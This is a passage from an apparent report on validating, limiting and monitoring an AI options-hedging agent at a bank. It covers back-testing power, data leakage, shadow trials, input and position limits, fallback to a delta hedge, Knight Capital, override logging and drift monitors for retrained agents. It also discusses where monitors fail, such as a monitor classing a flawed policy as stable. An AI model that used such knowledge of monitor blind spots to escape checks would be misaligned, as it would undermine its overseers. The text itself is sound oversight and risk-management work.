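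US banks do not yet have to take this test, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC included in a capital proposal on March 19, 2026. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memorandum *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), desks that want to use internal models would have to take both the attribution test and the back-test every quarter. A desk that failed the back-test would have to switch to the standardized calculation, which usually requires more capital. A poor attribution result would have no automatic consequences for the first three years. After that, a red result would also force the switch, and an amber result would reduce the bank's capital saving. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) describes the three-year delay as important for banks that are still upgrading their models.

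The comment period ended on June 18, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule*. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, point out that the proposal sets no deadline for implementation, which makes it hard for risk teams to get a budget. The OCC had not listed a final version among its bulletins by mid-November. The industry has resisted the attribution test before. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, asked for a less stringent test in a comment on an earlier version of the rules (reposted by Mondo Visione).

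Even a final rule would apply only to the desk's risk model, whoever or whatever chose the positions. But the idea behind the test is useful for a learned market model. The validators could proceed as follows:

1. Record the agent's holding and the options outstanding at the end of each day.
2. Calculate the next day's profit or loss from quoted index and option prices.
3. Calculate it again from only the variables that the market model generates, using the pricing model from the agent's training.
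4. Compare 250 such pairs, with the Basel thresholds as a starting point.

A low correlation would mean that the bank's real results depend on something missing from the market where the agent trained. A likely cause is the difference in implied volatility between strikes. Suppose the market model generates a single volatility each day, for options whose strike equals the index level. If the bank holds options with a strike of 100 and the index falls to 95, the volatility of those options may no longer match the simulated one.

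This version uses the real movements of each variable, so it cannot show whether the market model generates large movements often enough. It also gives a crash almost no weight. A day with a loss of 1,340 in one calculation and 470 in the other may be the worst day of the year in both, and its rank would then be the same. A single day can change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by at most 0.004. The validators should therefore also list the largest monetary differences between the two calculations and explain each one.

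### How many quarters a fair test needs

Suppose the agent truly is better than the delta hedge, even after the validators remove the effect of the index's direction. Let $d$ be its average advantage per quarter, divided by the standard deviation of that advantage from quarter to quarter. After $n$ separate quarters, the expected t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the average is from zero, is

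$$t = d\sqrt{n}$$

Researchers commonly want a t-statistic of at least 2. If $d$ is 0.2, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 100 quarters, or 25 years. It is 1.26 for the 40 separate quarters in ten years of data, and 1.04 for the 27 quarters from January 2020 to September 2026, which the market model was not trained on. Even with 100 quarters, the bank would get a t-statistic above 2 only half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The bank would need about 200 quarters to have an 80% chance of a result above 2.

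If the quarterly difference between the hedges has a standard deviation of 450, an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations is 90, or about $9 million a quarter on the $10 billion book. The bank could earn that for decades without being able to prove the advantage from results alone.

Estimates of expected shortfall are weaker still, since the worst 5% of 40 quarters is only two quarters.

Daily results are much better than quarterly ones for estimating how widely results vary, but they add almost nothing to an estimate of the average advantage, for the same reason that daily prices do not help to estimate a trend. If results are normally distributed, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ results is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 11% for 40 quarters and 1.4% for 2,520 days. Real daily results have fat tails, which might raise the second figure to 3%, still precise enough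 to detect a hedge that cuts daily variation by a tenth.

The drawback of this precision is that daily results depend on the value the bank assigns to the unexpired options. Fathi and Hientzsch call this the "book-keeping" price and note that a bank will judge its trader against it. If the book-keeping model is slow to reflect a rise in volatility, the better hedge may look worse for a few days. Small daily hedging errors can also add up to a large quarterly error if they tend to be in the same direction. The OCC and Federal Reserve wanted the frequency of a back-test to match the model's horizon. For models with long horizons, they recommended adding "early warning" measures over shorter periods, but the bank still had to do the full test.

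Selling new three-month options every week would not solve the problem, because each result would share 12 of its 13 weeks with the next.

### How hedging agents have done on real prices

Most published tests on real prices favor the agents, with some clear exceptions. The table brings together studies discussed earlier.

| Study | Real test data | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| François and colleagues | S&P 500 options, 2020 to 2023 | Hedge that corrects for delta and its changes | Agent consistently better |
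| Colombi and colleagues | S&P 500 options, 2019 to 2022 | Delta hedge; standard hedge with the same two instruments | About half the variation of the delta hedge; also less than the two-instrument hedge, at similar costs |
| Zernikov | S&P 500 options, 2015 to 2023, no trading costs | Daily Black-Scholes hedge | Fewer bad outcomes in most years; losses in adverse conditions in 2022, more variable results in 2023 |
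| Hashimoto and colleagues | Nikkei 225, January 2023 to February 2026 | Hedgers trained in simpler simulators | Training in a neural simulator gave worse results than Black-Scholes paths in four of twelve cases |
| He and colleagues | Five US shares, March 2020 crash | The same agents without adversarial training | Better on all five with a fixed simulator; mixed when its settings varied |
| Lucius and colleagues | S&P 500 fund, 2020 to 2023, costs of 0.18% | Holding the fund; simple trading rules | Sharpe ratio of 0.50, not clearly better than holding the fund |

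These studies are less independent than they look. Five of the six include 2020 in their tests, and those five all use US shares or options on them. The years 2020 to 2023 contain 16 separate quarters, with one crash and one long decline. If a smaller hedge happened to suit those events, several agents would look good for the same reason. Zernikov's longer period is useful because it includes years in which the smaller hedge did not help. Researchers whose agents lose to a delta hedge may also be less likely to publish, so the true record is probably worse than the table shows.

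Lucius and colleagues charged their agent 0.10% in transaction costs and 0.08% in slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price received. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about one divided by the square root of the number of years, or 0.5 for a four-year test, so a ratio of 0.50 is only one standard error from zero. Their result therefore deserves a closer look, even though its margin of error excludes zero.

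This may be because their test contains overlapping episodes. It has 7,529 steps, but 2020 to 2023 had only about 1,000 trading days. Counting each step as a separate day would make the test 30 years long and shrink the standard error to 0.18.

The agent's reward is the return on its index position minus costs, with no term for an option's gain or loss, so the test measures market timing more than hedging. The paper reports that simple delta hedges did worse but does not tabulate their results. Its yearly breakdown shows the agent losing money in both 2022 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the positive Sharpe ratio of 0.38 that another table gives for the same two years.

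However, the researchers scaled their inputs with training data only and made sure the agent had no access to a return before acting on it. Retraining the agent from three random starts gave an average test ratio of 0.45, and moving the data split by a year gave 0.52. The researchers describe their results as suggestive.

The studies give a bank reason to try a hedging agent on a small scale. They do not justify using it to hedge a $10 billion book, particularly because a bank can use a simple rule to apply their most consistent finding, which is that the hedge for an index call should usually be smaller than Black-Scholes prescribes.

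### Selecting the best back-test, and leaks from the future

A back-test also loses its value if the developers run many and keep the best. Suppose they train 20 policies, none of them better than the delta hedge, and test each on the 27 quarters since 2019. If the results are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2. On average, the best will appear to have an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations a quarter, almost twice the real advantage in the earlier example. To keep the chance of a false success near that of a single test, the validators would need to require a t-statistic of about 3.

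Lucius and colleagues tried 12 combinations of trading frequency and slippage, and the results on the test years influenced their choice. If 12 unrelated strategies had no merit, the best would on average have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 over four years. The 12 versions of one agent are closely related, so the distortion is smaller, but it still makes a ratio of 0.50 weaker evidence.

Leakage is a related fault, in which information from the test period reaches the developers or the agent before the test. It can happen in ways that are easy to miss:

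- The code scales the inputs with an average that includes the test years.
- The agent uses the closing level of volatility to choose a trade that the back-test then executes at the same close.
- The developers add price jumps to the market model after seeing March 2020, choose their size to match, and then test the agent on March 2020.

No check of the code will find the last of these, because the information is in the developers' memories. This is a serious concern in the running case, because the developers had to add large falls to the market model themselves, and everyone in the bank knows what happened in 2020. The developers can reduce the problem by using crashes before 2010 to set the size of these falls, but the validators can then no longer use those years as unseen data.

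Studies of trading agents built on language models often do not report such precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies that tested an agent's trades in a market or a simulation of one. Only 50 reported splitting their data by time so that the test came after the training period, 47 reported explicit trading costs, and 48 reported controls for survivorship bias (the error of testing only on companies that did not fail). Some of the others may have taken these steps without saying so. Language models have a further source of leakage, because their training text may describe the test period, but a hedging agent with four numerical inputs avoids it.

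In 2011, the OCC and Federal Reserve stated that good performance on data set aside during development was no substitute for back-testing. Under their current guidance, issued with the FDIC, testing during development can count as outcomes analysis, though validators are still supposed to review it. The 2011 rule is safer for a learned system, because developers who can train a new policy overnight will look at their set-aside data many times.

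A bank can protect itself by having the validators keep the test data, run the test and log every attempt. If the developers submit a second version after the first fails, the validators should raise the standard or wait for new data.

### Shadow running and small live positions

Only data that arrive after the bank freezes the policy are certain to be free of leakage. In shadow running, the agent receives live prices and proposes a holding every day, while the bank keeps trading its standard hedge. The bank records each proposal before the market moves and later calculates what the agent would have earned.

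A year of shadow running provides 250 daily results but only four separate quarters, so it cannot establish that the agent is better than the delta hedge. It can, however, reveal large faults quickly. Suppose the market model halved every price move, as the spreadsheet behind the London Whale's VaR model did. With normally distributed moves, about 31 days in a year would fall below the model's 1% level, instead of two or three. The validators would probably notice within two months. Shadow running also tests for problems that a back-test on clean historical data leaves out, such as a late volatility feed, a missing price or a public holiday that the code does not recognize.

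The Basel rules require a bank seeking supervisory approval for a capital model to provide one year of back-testing and attribution results. A year is also a reasonable minimum for the hedging agent's trial. But if volatility never rises above 20% in that year, the validators will have no new evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash, with volatility at 50%.

A shadow trial cannot measure the real cost of trading, because nobody fills the agent's orders. To measure it, the bank has to give the agent a small live position, perhaps 1% of the book. Trading costs are one of the few quantities the bank can learn quickly, since every trade is a new observation. If the gap between the expected and actual price varies by about 0.1% from trade to trade, 250 trades will measure the average cost to within about 0.006%, which is enough to distinguish the assumed cost of 0.05% from a true cost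 of 0.07%.

Small trades provide less information about how far large ones will move the price. Under the square-root law, a trial order 1% as large as the full order moves the price a tenth as far. In a thin market where the full order would move the price by 0.2%, the trial order would move it by 0.02%. To estimate the full order's effect, the bank would have to multiply the trial result by ten, which would also multiply any error in it by ten. It is therefore better to increase the position in steps and measure the cost again at each one.

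The 2011 guidance told banks to pay more attention to a model's limitations, and to make sure senior managers knew about them, when there was too little data for a proper back-test. After a good year of shadow running, an honest report to those managers on the agent in the running case would say that the systems work, that losses have stayed within the simulated range, and that nobody will know for many years whether the agent is better than the hedge it replaces.

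## Setting limits on use and monitoring the agent

While real results accumulate, the bank has to keep the agent within conditions the validators have tested and detect when those conditions no longer hold. It also needs a fallback for when the agent reaches a limit, because the options the bank has sold still need a hedge.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to use testing to set limits on their models. They said developers and validators should try extreme inputs to find where a model became unstable or inaccurate. If a model worked well only in certain ranges or market conditions, the bank should watch for situations that approached or went beyond those limits. They also said control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and internal auditors should evaluate how the bank set and monitored its limits.

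The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept little of this in 2026. They advise banks to limit the use of models that haven't yet been validated, to reassess a model's limitations over time, and to plan how they will respond to problems. They no longer tell banks to search for a model's boundaries or give anyone the authority to restrict its use.

A bank with a learned agent has good reason to keep the older procedure. A neural network returns a holding for any input, even one far from its training data, and the bank cannot tell from the holding alone whether the network has learned anything about such conditions.

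### Input ranges and March 2020

The simplest limit is a range for each of the policy's four inputs. The VIX can serve as a proxy for the volatility input, although the bank would use the volatility of its own three-month options, which usually moves less than the VIX.

The highest VIX close from 2010 to 2019 was 48.00, on August 8, 2011. A limit at that level would have switched the agent off on March 9, 2020, when the VIX closed at 54.46, a week before it closed at 82.69. By then the S&P 500 had fallen 19% from its February peak, including 7.6% that day. The index level would have been a slower signal, because for options sold at the peak, the index was still at 81% of the strike on March 9 and fell below 80% only on March 12.

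A warning level gives the bank time to prepare. The VIX closed above 38 on only about 1% of days in the training decade. In 2020 it first did so on February 27, seven trading days before it passed 48. In that time the bank could have stopped selling new options, checked its fallback hedge and decided who would make the switch to it.

The training range and the validated range can differ. If the developers added price jumps to the market model, the agent may have trained on many simulated days with volatility at 80. But the market behaved on those days as the developers had assumed it would, so the safer limit is the highest volatility in the real data.

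### Unusual combinations

Checking each input against its own range misses combinations of inputs that are each normal but rarely occur together. For example, volatility is usually low when the index is well above the strike, because prices have been rising. Suppose volatility and the index's level relative to the strike have a correlation of −0.8 in the training data. A day on which both are two standard deviations above average passes both range checks, but the agent was probably trained on few days like it.

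A standard measure that catches this is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the day's inputs, $\mu$ is their average in the training data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The distance $d$ is 2.1 when the index is two standard deviations below average and volatility is two above, and 6.3 when both are two above.

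The bank should measure how far each day is from two sets of data, the simulated quarters and the real decade. If a day is far from the simulated quarters, the policy has had little training on similar days. If it is close to the simulated quarters but far from the real decade, the policy has trained on similar days, but the model generated them without close examples in the real data. The distance measure works best when the data form a single oval cloud, which market data do not, so the validators could add the distance to the closest few training days.

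### Disagreement among market models

Disagreement between policies trained in different market models is another warning sign. The bank could train five policies, for example one each in the learned model, two retrained copies of it, a Heston model and a block bootstrap, and compare their holdings every day. On an ordinary day the holdings might range from 310 to 335 units per 1,000 options. If one day they range from 180 to 510, the right hedge depends on which model is correct, and the bank has no evidence to choose between them.

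This costs little at one trade a day. Agreement is weaker evidence, as with any models fitted to the same decade.

### Limits on positions and losses

These checks all monitor conditions, so the bank also needs limits on what the agent does, in case it makes a bad trade when conditions are normal. Suppose the agent must hold between 50% and 110% of the Black-Scholes delta. If delta is 520 units per 1,000 options, the agent can hold 260 to 572 units. On the $10 billion book, it could depart from the standard hedge by at most 26 million units, or $2.6 billion. Once the bank has tested the limit and found that it works, it can list the agent's exposure in the inventory as $2.6 billion instead of $10 billion.

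A loss limit is a weaker protection because it takes effect only after the loss. It should cover the options and the hedge together, since the hedge alone will often lose money even when it is working as intended. A breach should lead to a review rather than an automatic switch, which could force a large trade after one unlucky day.

The levels in this table are illustrative.

| Daily check | Warning | Switch to the delta hedge |
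|---|---|---|
| VIX close | Above 38 | Above 48 |
| Index as a percentage of the strike | Outside 85 to 115 | Outside 80 to 120 |
| Distance from the training data | Greater than on 99% of training days | Greater than on any tested day |
| Gap between the highest and lowest of five policies' holdings | 60 units | 150 units |
| One-day loss on options and hedge | Greater than on 99% of simulated days | A risk manager decides |

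If each of the five checks gave a false warning on 1% of days, independently of the others, the bank would see false warnings on about 12 days a year. Staff who see one every month may stop investigating them. A rate of 0.2% per check would cut this to two or three days a year, but warnings of real problems would come later.

### What the switch costs in a crisis

A hedging agent cannot stop by closing its positions, as a program that bets on prices can, because the options it hedges remain on the bank's books. If the agent sells all its index units, the bank has no protection against a rise in the index, and if it stops trading, the hedge goes out of date. The bank therefore has to switch to the fallback listed in its model inventory, the standard delta hedge.

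Suppose the agent reaches a limit while holding 200 fewer units per 1,000 options than the delta hedge. To switch to the delta hedge on the $10 billion book, the bank has to buy 20 million units, worth $2 billion. Trading would usually cost 0.05%, or $1 million, but $5 million if costs rose fivefold in a crisis. The purchase also moves the price. With daily volatility of 5% and trading volume of $400 billion, the square-root law gives a move of about 0.18%, which adds $3.5 million. The cost could be higher if other banks are switching at the same time.

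The larger risk comes from the new position, because the extra 20 million units lose $200 million if the index falls another 10%. On March 12 and 16, 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 9.5% and 12%, and the VIX rose by more than 20 points each day. A smaller hedge works better in those conditions, so an agent that still held one would probably have lost less than the delta hedge. The reason to switch is that the bank understands how the delta hedge will behave and has no evidence about how the agent will. The switch is a good example of what the Federal Reserve and OCC warned about in 2011, that an adjustment may look conservative without being so.

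One alternative is to fall back to a fixed share of delta, such as 62%, which would require almost no trading if the agent already held about that much. But the 62% assumes the usual link between falling prices and rising volatility, which may be what has broken down. A compromise is to move to the full delta hedge over several days.

The bank also needs a rule for switching back to the agent. The VIX closed at 54.46 on March 9, 47.30 on March 10 and 53.90 on March 11. A simple limit of 48 would have switched the agent off, on and off again in three days, and each switch would have cost roughly $8.5 million. If the bank had waited for ten closes in a row below 38, the agent would have stayed off until early May.

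The bank should test the switch to the delta hedge before it is needed, perhaps every quarter on a small part of the book. The test should include a failure of the volatility feed, because the agent and the delta hedge both use it. An old volatility does little harm when the index is at the strike, because delta is 0.52 at 20% volatility and 0.55 at 50%. It matters much more if the index has fallen to 80 and the strike is 100. The hedge for 1,000 three-month options is then about 15 units at 20% volatility and 221 at 50%.

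Aldridge and Krawciw argue that institutions should decide in advance how they will cut risk, using the hedge fund Situational Awareness as an example. The fund had a $45 billion book and fourfold leverage, and in July 2026 margin calls from its lenders forced it to sell. A person chose its trades, so checking an AI model would not have helped, but a schedule for reducing positions as losses grew might have.

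### A layer that corrects each trade

Limits can also act on each trade before it reaches the market. Zhang builds such a layer in *Tail-Safe Hedging*. The trained agent proposes a trade, and an optimization program replaces it with the closest trade that satisfies every limit:

$$\min_{u,\,\zeta\ge 0}\;\tfrac12(u-\hat u)^\top H(u-\hat u)+c^\top u+\rho\sum_i\zeta_i$$

Here $\hat u$ is the proposed trade and $u$ is the corrected one. $H$ sets the weight on each kind of departure from the proposed trade, $c$ is trading costs, and each $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which the program may violate a limit if it has to, at a heavy penalty $\rho$.

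Each limit has a function $h_i$ that is positive while the position $x$ is safe and zero at the boundary. The program requires

$$h_i(x_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\kappa_i\Delta t)\,h_i(x_t)-\zeta_i$$

where $\kappa_i\Delta t$ is the share of the remaining room that one trade may use. Suppose the agent may never hold more than 600 units, it holds 500, and the share is one half. It has 100 units of room and must keep at least 50, so it can go to 550 at most. If it proposes 590, the layer cuts the purchase from 90 units to 50. The next day it could go to 575. The holding can approach the limit but not pass it.

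Further constraints keep the position's exposure close to a target, cap each trade, and limit how much trades can change from one step to the next. A final constraint, the "gate," requires each trade to agree with a set of signals by at least a minimum amount. If that minimum is above zero, the formula also rejects a trade of zero, so the layer could force an agent to trade when it should wait.

Zhang tested the method in a simulated market for the S&P 500 and the VIX. The full system had smaller losses in the worst 1% to 3% of cases than the optimization program without the learned agent, and similar results otherwise. The paper shows this in charts but gives no numbers for the improvement. It also reports no violations of the hard limits whenever the program found a solution without using $\zeta$, but any such solution satisfies the limits by definition. An agent trained for average profit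 also stayed within the limits but did not reduce the worst losses in the same way, so the layer enforces the limits, while the smaller losses depend on the training objective.

The paper proves that a position that starts within the limits will stay there, under three main assumptions:

- **The program must find a solution with every $\zeta$ at zero.** Suppose the agent holds 520 units and can trade at most 100 a day. The index falls to 90, volatility rises to 40% and delta drops to 335. An upper limit of 110% of delta would be 368 units, so the agent has to sell 152. No trade satisfies both limits.
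- **The program must predict the next state to within a known error.** The proof requires a safety margin large enough to cover the biggest surprise, which the optimization problem in the paper leaves out. If a position loses 200 for each point the index falls and the bank allows for a surprise of 5 points, the margin is 1,000. A fall of 12 points would cost 2,400.
- **The limits must have a simple mathematical form.** Zhang approximates complicated ones and advises banks only to monitor those that the approximation fits poorly.

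A second theorem gives conditions under which tomorrow's problem will also have a solution, but it assumes the market changes little between steps. That assumption is most likely to fail in a crash. Zhang acknowledges that the guarantee lapses when the program has no solution. The paper's fallback when the optimization fails is the same program without the learned agent, which won't help if the limits conflict. A bank should instead go back to the delta formula, which always gives an answer.

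The running case does not need an optimizer because it has only one asset. The limits set a minimum and maximum holding, and if the agent goes past one of them, the closest safe choice is that limit. The layer is more useful for an agent that trades the index and several options at once. In either case, the developers should include the limits in training, as Zhang does, so that the agent practices trading from the positions the limits leave it in.

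The layer also records which limits changed each trade. Zhang suggests a review if the exposure or trading-rate limit is the tightest constraint on more than 60% of a day's decisions. When an agent is at a limit most of the time, the limits largely determine the hedge.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

On August 1, 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

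Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To handle a new type of retail order, its developers reused a flag that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. In July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

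When the market opened, the flag turned on Power Peg on that server, which kept sending orders for 212 customer requests that Knight had already filled. This produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with unwanted positions, long about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short about $3.15 billion in others.

Several safeguards could have limited the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. The account that collected the trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident, and while looking for the fault, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which turned on Power Peg there too.

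The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule is binding, unlike the model risk guidance, and applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a securities exchange or similar trading system. They must have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. Each firm must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with some exceptions, and review them regularly. Its chief executive must certify them each year.

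If the agent hedges with shares in an index fund, the rule applies to the broker that sends the orders. Index futures are regulated instead by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and are subject to the exchanges' own limits. The rule also covers only orders, so an agent that holds half the units it should hold can still send orders that pass every check.

Each of Knight's orders was small, so a cap on order size alone would not have stopped them. Aldridge and Krawciw propose two caps for AI agents that deal with customers, one on each action and one on the total over a period. Both would suit the hedging agent's execution code. The daily cap has to be high enough to allow the fallback to the delta hedge, which takes $2 billion of purchases in the earlier example.

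### What human overrides reveal

A person overrides a model by ignoring or changing its output. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. They said that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, were often a sign that the model needed revision. The 2026 guidance does not mention overrides.

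In the running case, the bank should record the agent's proposed holding, the trader's holding and the trader's reason before the market moves. It can then calculate what each holding would have earned. It takes a long time to collect enough overrides to tell skill from luck. If a trader makes 30 overrides in a year and 18 of them help, a trader with no skill would do at least that well 18% of the time. For 60 out of 100, the figure is 3%. Traders who always add index units will also look skilled in a rising market.

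The reasons for overrides can be useful much sooner. If 20 of the 30 overrides came in the last week before expiry, the validators should test the agent on that week, even if the overrides lost money.

An agent that sends its own orders may have no overrides, but that is not evidence of its quality if nobody is watching. Someone needs the authority and the practical ability to step in, which Morrison Foerster lists among the controls in the OCC's examiner framework. The bank should also count an override whenever its limits automatically correct the agent.

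### Approving a retrained agent

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to validate material changes to a model, and any redevelopment of it, before using the new version. The guidance did not define "material". For a neural network, the size of a change to the code or weights is a poor guide to whether the change is material, because a one-line change to the objective can alter every trade, while retraining from a new random start can change every weight and leave the trades almost the same.

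A better test is to compare behavior. The validators could keep a fixed set of 10,000 situations, including crises, and ask the old and new policies for a holding in each. They might call a change material if the two differ by more than 20 units per 1,000 options in over 5% of the situations, or by more than 100 in any. Some changes should count as material whatever the comparison shows:

| Change | What the bank should repeat |
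|---|---|
| New version of the market model | All tests of the market model and the policy |
| New objective or risk level | All tests of the policy |
| New data supplier | Data checks, and the fixed situations with the new data |
| New execution code | Accounting comparison, limits, and a check of every server |
| Six-month options added | Full validation for the new product |

In the side-by-side test that the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended, a new version that did not outperform the old one probably needed more work. This standard is too strict for the hedging agent if outperforming means earning a higher average profit, which could take decades to prove. The validators can instead require that the new policy's daily results vary no more than the old one's over a few months, that it does no worse in past crises, and that the developers can explain the days on which the two differ most.

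Retraining can also narrow the validated range. A bank that always retrains on the latest ten years of data will drop the 2020 crash in 2031. The highest VIX close in the data could then fall well below 82.69, and the bank should lower its limits to match.

### Agents that keep learning

An agent that retrains every night would go through about 250 versions between annual reviews under the 2011 guidance, so each review would cover only one of them. The simplest solution is to freeze the policy between approvals. The bank loses little, because one new day adds only 0.04% to a history of 2,520 days.

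If a bank allows continual learning, it has to validate the updating process and test each new version automatically. It should compare each version with the last one that people approved rather than the previous day's. If each daily update changed the agent's holding by 2 units, every update would pass a daily limit of 20, but after 100 days the holding could be 200 units away from the approved hedge. An annual review would still be useful for things that change slowly, such as the agent's purpose, limits and fallback.

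Aldridge and Krawciw offer a statistical monitor for agents whose behavior changes after approval. It measures regret, the loss from acting on a forecast cost $\hat c$ instead of the actual cost $c$. If a policy $\pi$ always makes the best choice for a given cost, then with $\Delta = c-\hat c$,

$$\text{regret} = -\int_0^1 \Delta\,\big[\pi(\hat c+u\Delta)-\pi(\hat c)\big]\,du \;\le\; -\Delta\,\big[\pi(c)-\pi(\hat c)\big]$$

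Suppose a policy trades 0.2 units less for each extra unit of cost, and the cost is one unit higher than forecast. The regret is then 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.2. If the policy becomes six times as sensitive to cost, both figures rise sixfold. The monitor raises an alarm when the average over the last 20 periods is far above its level during validation.

The test of the monitor used 500 simulated periods, with a policy's sensitivity rising from 0.2 to 1.2 at period 300. A version that could rerun the policy on altered costs gave its first alarm 7 periods after the change, compared with 55 for a version that only observed costs and trades. Neither gave a false alarm in the 100 periods used to check for this. Over many repeated simulations, the first version detected every change, and the second was about three times slower.

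The monitor is of little use for the hedging agent in the running case, because a bank that can rerun the policy can compute its holdings in the 10,000 fixed situations every night and detect any change at once by comparing them with the recorded answers. The monitor also can't distinguish a changed policy from a changed market. In the simulation, regret during validation is half the policy's sensitivity times the variance of costs. If cost swings doubled in size, the variance would quadruple and regret would rise from 0.10 to about 0.40, well above the alarm level of 0.25, even though the policy hadn't changed. The observation-only version could still help a bank that rents an agent from a vendor and sees only its trades, though 55 trading days is most of the life of a three-month option.

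The monitor is part of a four-layer framework that covers the agent's objective, its engineering controls, its combination with other vendors' components, and the risk that many firms make the same trades. The third layer, on combining components, is the most useful addition to ordinary model validation. It would make one person responsible for the whole chain of models, require a log of each vendor's model version, and secure the right to rerun a vendor's decision system on test inputs.

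The evidence that firms lack such controls is weaker than the paper suggests. Its figure for firms without an operational framework for agentic AI, 88%, comes from an informal LinkedIn poll. Aldridge and Krawciw also acknowledge that their monitor will classify a flawed policy as stable just as readily as a sound one. If the agent had bet on a false trend since the first day, the monitor would classify the bet as normal.

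## Assessing the combined risk of many agents

The tests described so far assess one agent at a time. But a bank may run several agents, and other banks hedge in the same markets. Each agent can pass its own validation and still add to a loss that none of the validations measured.

### Agents that fail together inside one bank

In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to manage model risk in the aggregate as well as model by model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept this advice in 2026. They attribute aggregate risk to dependencies among models, to shared assumptions, data or methods, and to anything else that could impair several models at once. Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance gives a way to measure aggregate risk.

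In the running case, the most important shared part is the market model. Suppose the bank trains a second agent in it for a $5 billion book, and the model has the fault described earlier, raising volatility only half as much as it should when the index falls. A 5% fall then costs the first book an extra $50 million and the second an extra $25 million. Because these losses have the same cause, they add up to $75 million, whereas two unrelated errors of these typical sizes would typically combine to about $56 million.

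The same arithmetic works for any number of agents. If $n$ agents have daily hedging errors (the profit or loss on options and hedge together) with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ each and an average correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}$$

For ten agents at $1 million each, that is $4.4 million with a correlation of 0.1 and $9.1 million with a correlation of 0.8.

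The correlation under stress matters most, and a bank can't estimate it well from its own results. The worst 5% of trading days in a year are only 12 or 13 days. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 12 days is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Picking out extreme days also tends to raise the measured correlation, even if the underlying relationship never changes.

A better approach is for the bank to create the stress itself by running all its frozen policies through the same scenarios, such as March 2020, and adding up the losses. It can then damage one shared part at a time, for example by delaying the volatility feed by a day for every agent, and record the total extra loss next to that part in the inventory. This would show which shared part could do the most harm, which a single correlation cannot show.

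Aldridge and Krawciw simulated two agents to illustrate crowding, in which many traders hold the same positions. The risk of a joint drawdown, or fall from a previous peak, rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data are synthetic, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a real market.

### Hedgers who sell as prices fall

No bank can run this test on other banks' agents, although their trades affect the prices at which its own agent trades. As the index falls, a bank that has sold call options sells some of the index units it holds as a hedge. In the running case, the bank responds to a 1% fall by selling about 40 units for every 1,000 options, or $400 million of the index for a $10 billion book.

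Suppose many banks have sold such options, and each $10 billion of selling lowers the index by 0.2%. Their sales after a first fall push the index down further, which leads to more sales. If $s$ is the first fall and $k$ is the further fall that hedging causes for each 1%, the total is

$$\frac{s}{1-k}$$

| Options hedged by all banks | Sales after a 1% fall | $k$ | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
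| $250 billion | $10 billion | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| $500 billion | $20 billion | 0.4 | 1.67% |
| $1,000 billion | $40 billion | 0.8 | 5% |

With four times as many options, the extra fall is sixteen times as large. At $1,250 billion, each round of selling would be as large as the one before, and the fall would continue until other buyers arrived or the hedgers had nothing left to sell.

The example is simplified. Under the square-root law, large sales move prices less than in proportion to their size, which would make the spiral milder. Every option also has a buyer, and a buyer who hedges makes the opposite trades, so only the hedgers' net position matters, and no single bank knows it. The agent never encountered such a spiral in training, because hedging doesn't move the index in its training market.

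### October 1987

The best-known case involved portfolio insurance, a strategy that large investors used to limit their losses on shares. They used a computer model derived from option pricing to calculate how much to sell as the market fell, usually through index futures. In effect, they traded like a bank hedging options it had sold. The official account is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady report.

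By October 1987, portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after the market fell 10%. Bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers started a decline on October 14.

| Date | Fall in the Dow Jones index | Portfolio insurers' sales of futures |
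|---|---|---|
| October 14 | 95 points | $0.5 billion |
| October 15 | 57 points | $1.0 billion |
| October 16 | 108 points | $2.1 billion |
| October 19 | 508 points (22.6%) | $4.0 billion |

By the close on October 16, the insurers' formulas called for sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had managed to sell less than $4 billion. Other traders understood the formulas well enough to expect more sales, and they sold first. On October 19, three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. The task force estimated that the formulas called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode. It blamed an "illusion of liquidity", since each investor had assumed that it could sell quickly, which was true only if the others did not try to sell at the same time.

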